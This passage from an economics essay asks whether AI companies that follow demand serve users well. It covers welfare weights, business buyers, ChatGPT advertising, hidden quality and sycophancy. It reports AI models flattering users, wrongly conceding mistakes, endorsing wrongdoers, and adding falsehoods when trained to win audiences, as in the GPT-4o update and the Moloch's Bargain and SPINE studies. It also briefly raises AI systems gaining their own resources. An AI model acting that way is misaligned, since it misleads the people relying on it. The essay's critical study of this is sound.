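This weighting corrects for the effect of income on willingness to pay. The exponent, 1.3, is an estimate of how fast the marginal utility of income falls as income rises. If marginal utility is proportional to 1/*y*^1.3, where *y* is income, a person would pay about *y*^1.3 × Δ*u* for a feature that raises their utility by Δ*u*. Multiplying by the weight cancels the *y*^1.3 and leaves Δ*u* times a number that is the same for everybody. Logarithmic utility corresponds to an exponent of 1.

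Here are the two features again with weights, assuming a national median income of $20,000 and the same payments as before.

| Exponent | Investor's weight | Farmer's weight | Feature A, weighted | Feature B, weighted | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain dollars) | 1 | 1 | $199,900 | $79,900 | 0.4 to 1 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 10 | $20,000 | $799,000 | 40 to 1 |
| 1.3 | 0.050 | 20 | $10,000 | $1,595,000 | 159 to 1 |
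| 1.5 | 0.032 | 32 | $6,300 | $2,527,000 | 400 to 1 |

The choice of median cancels out, so it doesn't affect the last column. The exponent has a large effect, and experts disagree about its value. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting future benefits lists estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5, and uses 1.0. So British officials use one value to compare richer and poorer people today and another to compare people today with their presumably richer successors. But feature B comes first for any exponent above about 0.2, which is far below all of these estimates.

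The UK government requires analysts to show the unweighted figures next to the weighted ones, so ministers can see how much of the result comes from the weights. It also lets analysts value some benefits without starting from what people would pay. They can use survey data to estimate how much something changes people's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, and a one-point change for one person for one year counts the same whoever that person is. An AI company could try this with its own users, although it would be hard to detect a single feature's effect on something as broad as life satisfaction.

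Another difficulty is that people may not keep all of a benefit they receive. The UK Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) considers how benefits in one market pass through into others. If a faster train leads landlords near the station to raise rents, some of the gain goes from commuters to landlords. Similarly, if Feature B helped enough farmers grow more, crop prices might fall, and part of the benefit would go to the people who buy the crops. An analyst would then need to know the buyers' incomes as well as the farmers'.

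In the United States, weights lasted little more than a year. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews federal regulations, issued a new version of Circular A-4, its guidance on estimating their costs and benefits. It let agencies use weights like Britain's, with an exponent of 1.4. If the median household income is $75,000, a dollar would count as about $4.70 for a household on $25,000 and about 10 cents for one on $400,000. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 until the office rescinded it in February 2025. President Trump had ordered this in January in *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), an executive order that also brought back the 2003 version. The order is about cutting regulation in general and contains no argument about weights, so the withdrawal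 is evidence that they are politically contentious, not that they are flawed.

Economists had objected on other grounds. All the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis opposed the weights when the office proposed them. One objection is that weights can justify very wasteful ways of helping people. With a weight of 4.7, an agency could spend up to about $116,000 to protect a poor family's $25,000 house from flooding. The family would much rather have $70,000 in cash, which would cost taxpayers less.

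Even without weights, American agencies don't always follow willingness to pay. Rich people will usually pay more than poor people to reduce their risk of dying, but agencies put the same value on reducing the risk for everyone. Otherwise, a rule that saved lives in a rich suburb would look better than one that saved as many in a poor town.

### Leaving redistribution to taxes

Defenders of demand draw on the second welfare theorem to reply that inequality should be left to taxes, and the flood example supports them. *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax* (Kaplow and Shavell 1994) applies a precise version of this argument to legal rules. Suppose high earners pay 30% of their income in tax, and a court adopts an inefficient rule that in effect takes another 1% from them for the benefit of the poor. High earners now lose 31 cents of each extra dollar. If the government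 instead kept the efficient rule and raised the tax to 31%, they would lose the same 31 cents and have the same reason to work. The poor could receive the same money, and avoiding the inefficient rule's waste would leave something extra to share.

Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a rule that shifts the cost of accidents from poorer people to richer ones but wastes $250 per person by making rich people too careful and poor people too careless. If the government used the efficient rule and a steeper income tax instead, everyone would be exactly as well off as under the first rule, and the government would collect $8,250 per person instead of $8,000. It could use the extra $250 per person to make everyone better off.

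The same reasoning applies to products. Building feature B to reduce inequality would discourage work in the way a tax does, because people want high incomes for what they can buy. If companies in general made better products for the poor and worse ones for the rich, a high income would buy less, and people would have less reason to earn one. Users of B would also value it less than others would have valued A. It would be better to build A and have the government collect $100,000 from the investors, or from the company's profit, and give $5 to each farmer.

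This argument is strong where it applies, and it is a good reason for a company not to adjust every feature to its users' incomes. But it relies on income being a good guide to who needs help. If two people earn the same and one of them can't use her hands, a better dictation feature helps her in particular, while an income tax treats them alike. A disability benefit could provide some of the same help, but probably not all of it.

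More importantly, somebody has to make the transfer. Kaplow and Shavell mention the possibility that taxes redistribute too little because of the balance of political power, but they leave open what this implies for the role of courts in a democracy. They also doubt that courts could redistribute much without legislators noticing. The concern about democracy is reasonable for judges, who might be giving people what an elected legislature had decided not to give them. It has less force against a company that builds feature B, because no legislature has decided that engineers should work on whatever rich people will pay most for.

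It also matters whether the customers and the poor live in the same country. If the investors and the farmers are all British, Parliament can tax one group and pay the other, and a company can fairly leave the matter to voters even if it dislikes the result. But if the investors are in California and the farmers are in Malawi, no single government answers to both. The American government could tax the investors and send the money to Malawi as aid, but aid budgets don't rise because an AI company builds one feature instead of another. The farmers also can't vote for the people who set those budgets.

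Welfare weights don't solve this problem, at least as governments use them. The UK government defines a proposal's social value as its value to UK residents. Its method would favour feature B by 159 to 1 if the farmers lived in Britain, but if they live in Malawi, it gives B no value and favours A.

That is a defensible rule for a government that answers to its own residents. But a company that says it works for all of humanity has a wider aim than any government, so it can't assume that governments will correct for the inequality it ignores. The company could make the transfer itself by building feature A and sending each farmer $5 from the proceeds. If it could deliver the money cheaply, this would be better than building B, for the reason Kaplow and Shavell give. But if neither the company nor anyone else will pay the farmers, the choice is between A alone and B alone, and B does more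 good on any of the usual estimates.

### If people lose their wages

So far we have treated incomes as fixed, but AI may change them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could weaken most people's influence over what the economy produces, since consumers have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work. Wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does the work instead, money will no longer flow mainly to workers, and households will be able to buy less unless governments redistribute far more than they do now.

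This would change what demand measures even if nobody's needs changed. Suppose a feature would do a clerk as much good as before, but she has lost her job to an AI system and her income has fallen from $60,000 to $15,000. With logarithmic utility, she would now pay only a quarter as much for it. A company that followed demand would treat the feature as less valuable because AI had made her poorer. (Her lost wages are also a harm in their own right, but that is a separate matter from how much her demand counts.)

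Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people could be disempowered. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even their basic needs, for example because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy and drive up the price of necessities. In relative disempowerment, people may stay well off but control a shrinking share of the economy.

If workers' share of income falls, they can lose most of their influence over what companies build, even if they become no poorer. Suppose an economy has an income of 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to the people who own businesses and land. AI raises the total to 400, but the workers' share falls to 15%, so they still get 60. If prices stay the same, workers are no poorer. But the owners now get 340, and they would pay eight and a half times as much as before for the same gain in utility. Features that help owners would then bring in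 much more money than features that help workers, so companies that follow demand would build more features for owners.

All of this is far from certain. The share of income going to labour stayed fairly steady through earlier waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines replaced people only at narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, so workers could move into other work, whereas AI could compete with people at almost all mental work. They also suggest that AI systems might come to control resources of their own. That is more speculative, but the argument about wages doesn't depend on it, because workers would also lose purchasing power if a few people owned all the AI.

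People without wages could still have money if they owned shares in AI companies or received a basic income from the state. The advice to let companies follow demand while governments redistribute would then matter more than it does now, because far more people would depend on the redistribution. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep redistributing. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from taxes on AI profits instead, it would have much less reason to listen to them.

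## When the payer is not the user

Weights and transfers correct for how much each buyer can afford, but using them still assumes that the buyer is the person the product is for. In AI that is often untrue. Suppose a midwife writes her handover notes with a tool that her hospital buys from a small software firm, which in turn buys access to a model from an AI company. If the midwife finds the tool maddening, the AI company loses money only if the hospital notices and cares enough to cancel.

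### Whose demand reaches the company

The midwife is the user, the hospital is a business customer that buys for others, and the software firm is the operator. If the tool were free and carried advertisements for nursing shoes, there would be an advertiser too. How the company charges determines which of them it has to please.

| How the company charges | Who decides to pay | What raises revenue |
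|---|---|---|
| Personal subscription | The user | More people finding the product worth its price |
| Seats for staff | The employer | Savings or extra output that the employer can see |
| Metered access to the model | The operator, or a firm using the model itself | More use of the model |
| Advertising | The advertiser | More users who see an ad and might buy |

Even a buyer who uses the model directly may want something different from what earns the company most. Under metered access, the customer pays per token, a chunk of text about the length of a short word. Anthropic charges $20 for a million tokens written by its model Claude Opus 5.5, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors. The customer pays $1 if the model writes 50,000 tokens while fixing a bug, and 20 cents if it writes 10,000. The customer would prefer the 20-cent fix, but Anthropic earns more from the $1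 fix, at least until the customer finds a cheaper competitor.

### How much business buyers count

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Most of its revenue comes from a small number of organisations. At the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and about 250 had brought in more than $10 million (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). According to Sacra, the 11,900 supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of the year's revenue. Around 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest.

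That is about $2.2 million for each large customer and $230 for each small one, so the average large customer brings in as much revenue as 9,500 small ones. Suppose a change to Claude led the large customers to spend 1% more. Anthropic would gain $261 million a year, which is more than it would lose if the same change drove away a million of the small customers.

OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* that the company's revenue for the quarter was about $10 billion and that more than half came from business customers for the first time.

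These figures show how much influence business buyers could have, but they may not use all of it. A large customer may itself be a software company with many users, and it will lose them if its product is bad. Buyers and users also want the same thing on many questions. A bank that pays for a coding assistant and the programmer who uses it both want code that works.

The payer and the user want different things when the payer gains at the user's expense. A phone company might pay more for a customer-service chatbot that talks people out of cancelling. An employer might want an assistant that reports what its staff ask about, while the staff would rather it didn't. Employers also tend to judge AI by the costs it saves them, which can include the user's wage. The consultancy Bain asked about cost savings when it surveyed nearly 1,000 companies about their AI spending, and Axios' *Anthropic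 faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes its finding that "the value didn't arrive".

Anthropic's constitution for Claude lets operators restrict what Claude does for users, but not turn it against them. A phone company can therefore have a chatbot that only discusses phones, but not one that lies about how to cancel. Demand doesn't explain this protection, since Anthropic is refusing to sell something that some of its customers might well buy.

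### What workers want and what gets built

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared what American workers want from AI with what AI can do and what start-ups are building. They surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations on 844 tasks from their jobs. After considering whether they enjoyed a task and whether they might lose their job, workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they would like an AI agent to take it over entirely. Separately, 52 AI experts rated how well AI could do the tasks.

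Workers favoured automating 46% of the tasks, most commonly because it would free up time for more valuable work. Many wanted help without being replaced. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI.

Shao and colleagues then matched the tasks with start-ups backed by Y Combinator, an American investor in very young companies. About 41% of the matches were with tasks that workers had little wish to hand over to AI, including some that AI could already do well.

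This is evidence of a gap between what users want and what investors fund, but it is weaker than it first looks. Workers were unenthusiastic about automating roughly 54% of the tasks, so start-ups seem to choose tasks that workers want automated somewhat more often than if they picked at random. Y Combinator's start-ups are also only a small part of AI investment. And workers' wishes can be a poor guide to the general good. A radiographer may enjoy reading scans that a machine would read more safely, in which case her patients would be better off if her employer overruled her.

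Employers have no particular reason to buy the AI tools their staff would like. If automating invoices saves $10,000 a year and automating product design saves $50,000, an employer will pay more to automate design, even if the designers love designing and everyone hates invoices. The designers' enjoyment affects the sale only if losing it is likely to make them resign or demand higher pay.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

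In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads at the bottom of ChatGPT's answers for US users of the free version and of Go, an $8-a-month subscription (Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026)). The test began in February. By late October OpenAI was offering ads in 89 countries, and over 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

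OpenAI's ad business is growing fast but is still a small share of its revenue. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cites OpenAI's finance chief as saying that annualized ad revenue was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. The $2 billion figure is about 5% of OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue.

OpenAI promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* says ad revenue supports wider access to AI, and that people who dislike ads can move to a more expensive plan or, on the free version, accept fewer messages a day. At launch, the company also ruled out showing ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics, or to anyone it believed to be under 18 (MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format*).

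OpenAI runs the software that picks ads separately from the model that writes answers (EconoTimes 2026, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*). This separation is supposed to keep ads from affecting the answers. To choose the ads, a language model reads the conversation, works out what the user may be looking for and nominates ads that might fit. Advertisers then compete in an auction (Osmundson 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*).

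*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users could trust a model to put accuracy before profit if its developer trained it to bring in advertising revenue. Separating ads from answers partly addresses this concern, since it should stop a shoe company from paying for praise of its shoes. But OpenAI also decides what kinds of answers the model gives, and some kinds attract more ads. If someone asks why his shed roof leaks, a short answer might tell him to replace a perished washer. A longer one might also compare roofing sheets, which gives a seller of roofing sheets a reason to bid. The longer answer is likely to earn more, even though neither favours any advertiser.

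On a broad reading OpenAI's promise forbids training the model to prefer the second answer, because ads would then be influencing answers after all. It would be hard for an outsider to check, though. Comparing the answers of users who see ads with the answers of users who don't would reveal nothing if both groups used the same model. There is no need to assume that OpenAI does this in order to see that the incentive exists, and it grows with advertising's share of revenue. (Advertisers also gain when people simply spend longer with a product, which raises the question of whether users are glad of it afterwards.)

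Less seems to be known about how the ads affect users than about how well they work for advertisers, and even the evidence on advertisers is mixed. A few days before OpenAI announced in August that ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that the ads weren't performing (MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026)). Advertisers have kept spending since then, so the ads presumably work for some of them. But we can't tell from revenue whether users are discovering things they are glad to have or buying things they didn't need.

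Ads may also become harder to distinguish from answers. In September OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with some American advertisers, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026). An agent that a hotel chain pays for is unlikely to be designed to keep the chain's wishes out of its answers to users.

### The marginal customer

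Even when users pay for themselves, a company may earn nothing extra by serving them better. Ten people subscribe to a service that each values at $20 a month, and the company charges $20. The company can afford one of two equally expensive improvements.

Improvement A adds $18 of value for each of five subscribers and nothing for the others. If the company raised the price to $38, only those five would pay it, and revenue would fall from $200 to $190. The best price would still be $20, so A wouldn't increase revenue. Improvement B adds $5 of value for each of the ten subscribers. The company can raise the price to $25 without losing anyone, which increases revenue by $50. It builds B, although A is worth $90 to subscribers and B only $50. The subscribers would also have kept the whole benefit of A, whereas the higher price takes away everything they gain from B.

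The economist Michael Spence proved a general version of this in 1975, in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*. Line customers up from the keenest to the least keen, and let *P(x, q)* be what customer number *x* would pay for a product of quality *q*. If the company sells to *x* people at one price, the price can be no higher than *P(x, q)*, because customer *x* would otherwise leave. This is the marginal customer, the one who is just undecided. Now suppose the company improves quality slightly and keeps the same number of customers. Its revenue rises by

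*x* × (what the improvement is worth to customer *x*)

while the total value to customers rises by

*x* × (what the improvement is worth to the average customer)

The company therefore builds too little of a feature if the marginal customer values it less than the average customer does, and too much if the marginal customer values it more. Spence's comparison holds the number of customers fixed, but a company with market power usually also sells to too few people. That changes who the marginal customer is, so the overall effect on quality can go either way.

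For a chatbot, the marginal customer might be someone who makes birthday cards with it and keeps meaning to cancel. A historian who uses it every day to read old handwriting would stay even at three times the price. Because she won't cancel, a company that tracks cancellations will learn much more about the card maker's needs than about hers.

### People with uncommon needs

Milton Friedman praised markets because a man who wants an unusual colour of tie can have it, whatever the majority prefers. Joel Waldfogel replied in *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007) that this is true only if making a new kind of tie is cheap. If a product has high fixed costs, meaning costs that don't depend on how many people use it, a person gets what they want only if enough others want it too. His best-known evidence is that black Americans listen to more radio in cities with larger black populations, where more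 stations cater for them. A larger white population doesn't have that effect, because the two groups mostly like different stations.

Suppose it costs $1 million a year to make a voice assistant work well for people who stammer. If 30,000 customers would each pay an extra $20 a year for this, the company would lose $400,000 a year. With 60,000 such customers, it would make a profit. The assistant would be worth the same to each person in both cases, but 30,000 customers are too few to cover the cost.

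The company is right not to do the work for 30,000 customers if benefit is measured by adding up dollars, since the work costs more than they would pay. But the market can also fail by that measure. Suppose 60,000 customers stammer, and 20,000 of them would pay $40 each while the other 40,000 would pay $10 each. The work is worth $1.2 million to them, which is more than it costs, but the company can collect at most $800,000 if it charges everyone the same price, so it doesn't do the work.

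### Tiers, customisation and rivals

The natural reply to Spence is that companies can charge more than one price. In the example with ten subscribers, the company could put improvement A in a premium plan at $38 and keep the ordinary plan at $20. Revenue would rise by $90, so the company would choose A over B. AI companies already do something like this. Sacra reports that Claude's personal plans cost $20, $100 or $200 a month. Metered charges, which supplied 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, work in a similar way, because the historian pays more if her tool improves and she puts more manuscripts through it.

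This reply works well for anything a company can leave out of the cheaper plan, such as longer tasks or a stronger model. It works less well for the model's character, because a company could sell honesty as a premium feature only by making the ordinary model less honest. Firms have deliberately made cheaper products worse before. The French engineer Jules Dupuit observed in 1849 that railways left third-class carriages without roofs, which would have cost very little, to frighten off passengers who could afford second class. Ads on the cheaper plans may partly serve the same purpose.

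Customisation is a better answer to Waldfogel, because AI models are much more adaptable than radio stations. A dyslexic user can ask for short sentences without anyone having to build a product for dyslexic people first. But instructions can't give a model an ability it lacks, and a voice assistant that mishears stammered speech will mishear the instruction too.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, cut the fixed cost. The coding company Cursor built its model Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot had already trained. A charity could similarly adapt an open speech model for people who stammer, without needing a company's permission or paying for the original training. Someone would still have to collect the recordings and adapt the model, but far fewer users would be needed to justify that work.

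Competition strengthens all of this. If one company neglects the five subscribers who want improvement A, another can build it and charge them up to $38. Large customers already move work between OpenAI and Anthropic as new models come out, and Anthropic told investors that lower prices and discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Companies also compete on who pays them. After OpenAI announced in January that it would test ads, Anthropic ran a Super Bowl campaign promising to keep Claude free of them, so users who don't want advertisers to shape their chatbot have an alternative.

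Companies compete to please whoever chooses the product. If a hospital chooses the software a midwife uses, a rival wins the contract by pleasing the hospital. If the vendor charges by use, the midwife has a little influence, because software that staff avoid brings in little money, but the hospital can remove that influence by making the software compulsory.

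## What customers cannot judge

The third premise of the argument for demand is that customers know what they are getting. If they can't tell which product is better, a company earns nothing extra for making it. For example, if a hospital doesn't notice that its midwives' software sometimes gets a drug dose wrong, it renews the contract, and the software firm has no financial reason to fix the fault.

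### Why hidden quality disappears

In 1970 the American economist George Akerlof showed how hidden differences in quality can ruin a market. His example was used cars, where the seller knows whether the car is a bad one (a "lemon") and the buyer doesn't. Software can have the same problem. Suppose three firms sell tools that check a tenancy agreement for unfair terms. Each firm may know how well its own tool works, while customers may not be able to tell.

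| Tool | How often it misses an unfair term | Cost per sale | Worth to a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | $50 | $60 |
| Middling | 40% | $30 | $36 |
| Poor | 70% | $10 | $12 |

If buyers could tell the tools apart, each would sell for something between its cost and its worth. If they can't, they will pay at most the average worth, $36. At that price the good firm loses $14 on every sale, so it stops selling. Buyers who realise this will then pay at most $24, the average worth of the remaining tools. That doesn't cover the middling firm's costs, so it leaves too, and only the poor tool remains. Economists call this adverse selection. Many people would have paid $55 for the good tool, but its maker can't convince them that it is the good one.

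An AI company spends much of its money on training, before it sells anything, so a good model is unlikely to disappear from the market once it exists. The harm comes earlier, when the company decides what to improve. If the same $10 million could make a model either faster or more accurate about tenancy law, and users notice speed but not accuracy, the company will earn more by making it faster. An AI company also knows less about what it sells than Akerlof's car dealer does. It may know how often its model gets tenancy law wrong, but not whether the model answered a particular tenant's question correctly.

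### Which answers people can check

In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience qualities, which the buyer discovers through use. Three years later, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which are hard to judge even after use. Products with such qualities are called credence goods. For example, a patient who feels well after a surgeon removes his appendix still doesn't know whether he needed the operation.

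Customers can judge some qualities of a chatbot before they use it, others soon afterward, and some perhaps never. Price and speed are easy to compare in advance. A programmer finds out within seconds whether the chatbot's code runs, and a cook finds out by dinner whether its recipe works. But code that runs may still store passwords unsafely, and the customer may never find out. Most minor illnesses pass whatever the patient does, so someone who follows bad advice about one will usually recover and may credit the advice. A tenant who gets wrong legal advice finds out only if there is a dispute. Personal advice is probably the hardest to check. If a man drops a friend because a chatbot agreed that the friend was selfish, he will never see how the friendship would have gone.

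Market demand may be a decent guide to quality in programming but a bad one in medicine or law. Kenneth Arrow explained in 1963 why medical care doesn't behave like an ordinary market. People need it unpredictably, they can't try a treatment beforehand, and even good treatment sometimes fails. The doctor also knows much more than the patient, and both know it, so the patient has to trust the doctor. Arrow thought that licences, codes of ethics and the expectation that doctors put patients' needs before profit developed partly to make this trust reasonable.

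Arrow's argument doesn't depend on medical licensing working well. Milton Friedman saw licensing mainly as a way for doctors to keep out competitors, and he may have been partly right. But if patients can't judge treatment, they are still better off with a doctor who doesn't measure its quality by what they will pay for. The same would apply to a company whose chatbot gives medical advice.

### How approval enters training

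AI companies first train a model to predict text and then train it on examples of good answers. Many then use people's approval to train it further, in three steps.

1. People see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer, or users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
2. The company trains a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict these judgements by giving each answer a score. In the usual method, if the scores of answers A and B are *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%.
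3. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The chatbot gets better at winning approval, but whether it also becomes more accurate depends on how often the people judging it can spot errors. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers about tenancy law, each with one blunt, correct answer and one wrong answer that agrees with the user. When raters spot the error, they choose the correct answer. When they don't, they choose the agreeable one three times out of four. If they spot 40 of the errors, the correct answer wins 55 times. If they spot only 20, it wins 40 times. The raters like agreement equally in both cases, but the agreeable answer wins more often than the correct one only when the errors are harder to spot.

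### Do people reward flattery?

The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found all of them sycophantic. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

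They then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although no single feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points. People were also more likely to prefer truthful answers. In another test, on 266 common misconceptions, the reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, as one would expect if they can reward the truth only when they recognise it.

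Newer work suggests that people's preference for agreement is fairly weak. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded answers from three large collections of human choices. In the data Sharma and colleagues used, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on answers, and only 1.5 points in a collection from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

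When Chatbot Arena's users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, however, the gap rose to 23.4 points, but in the five-country collection it was slightly negative. Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users who choose between answers on an open site, so they probably resemble paying customers more than hired raters do.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, question whether approval is the main cause of sycophancy. They studied three small models whose developers had published every stage of training, and measured sycophancy in three ways after each stage. Most of it was present before preference training began. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of earlier training data may matter more than users' preferences.

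It would therefore be unfair to say that customers' vanity created sycophancy. But the third premise holds only if customers can get rid of it. If people noticed flattery and disliked it, training on their approval should remove it, yet the finished models that Yang and colleagues studied still scored between 74% and 87% on a test of flattery in personal advice. Sharma and colleagues made the same point about Claude 2.

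### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a sycophantic model. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But the model did well on the standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group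 of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI went with the users over the testers and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the update also contradicted the company's published rules for its models. OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

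This is unusually direct evidence about demand, because a company measured what users liked, acted on it, and ended up with a worse product by the company's own standards. The evidence has limits, since a thumbs-up is free, unlike a subscription, and users' complaints were themselves a kind of demand that helped bring about the withdrawal within days. But people complained because the flattery was blatant. If the update had been half as sycophantic, the user trial would probably have looked just as good, and there might have been no outcry.

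### Bad advice that people trust

Subtler flattery can change what people do without bothering them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The models were also given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

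Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people each discussed a quarrel from their own life with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those who used the sycophantic one ended up about one point more convinced that they were in the right, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people also rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality.

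In another of the experiments, people read advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a person. The label did not significantly change how much the advice swayed them, so telling users that they are talking to a machine is unlikely to protect them.

The experiments measured intentions straight after one conversation, so nobody knows how many participants later apologised. Each participant also used only one version of the chatbot, which is realistic, since most users see only one answer. Someone who had tried both versions might have preferred the franker one, just as many people value a friend who tells them when they are wrong. If a company compared the two chatbots by ratings, trust or repeat use, it would choose the one that made people less willing to apologise.

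### Training a model to win customers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when a developer trains a model directly on commercial success. El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions. Another AI model played 20 customers, who chose between two pitches at a time. El and Zou trained the writers on the winning pitches and, in one version, on the customers' comments as well. They did the same with election messages judged by simulated voters and news posts judged by simulated social media users. They then checked how often the pitches, messages and posts contained falsehoods.

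These are the results for the version that included the audience's comments.

| Task | Model | Wins against the untrained model, above 50% | False or misleading before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
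| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods rose in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In the sixth, Llama became both more popular and more accurate on social media. Some relative increases were large, with Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripling, but in sales the increase was at most half a percentage point, and over 97% of the pitches remained honest by this measure. Real people who were shown pairs of pitches chose the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 comparisons, so simulated customers were at least a rough guide to real ones.

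One of the trained model's pitches for a smartwatch case described the case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't check this. A real buyer who opened the box and found hard plastic could return the case. The experiment therefore probably overstates the problem for watch cases, and is closer to what happens with medical advice or financial products, where the buyer may never find out that a claim was false.

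### Sycophancy in current models

Companies have reduced sycophancy since 2025. OpenAI began scoring conversations for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, in early trials on real users, this and other changes made sycophancy 69% less common in GPT-5's main model than in GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less common for paying users.

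Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes about 38,000 conversations from March and April where users asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship problems. In a test built from real conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor.

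Companies have removed much of the flattery from their models, which would be hard to explain if demand always rewarded it. They may have feared another embarrassment like GPT-4o, or decided that flattery was bad for people whether or not it sold. Either way, they had to measure sycophancy separately because approval alone hadn't revealed it.

Models still show a lot of sycophancy when users persist. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests this with an AI system that plays a user who is sure of something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and argues for up to 25 turns. A model fails if it states the falsehood as true in its own voice.

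| Model | Failed within 5 turns | Failed within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
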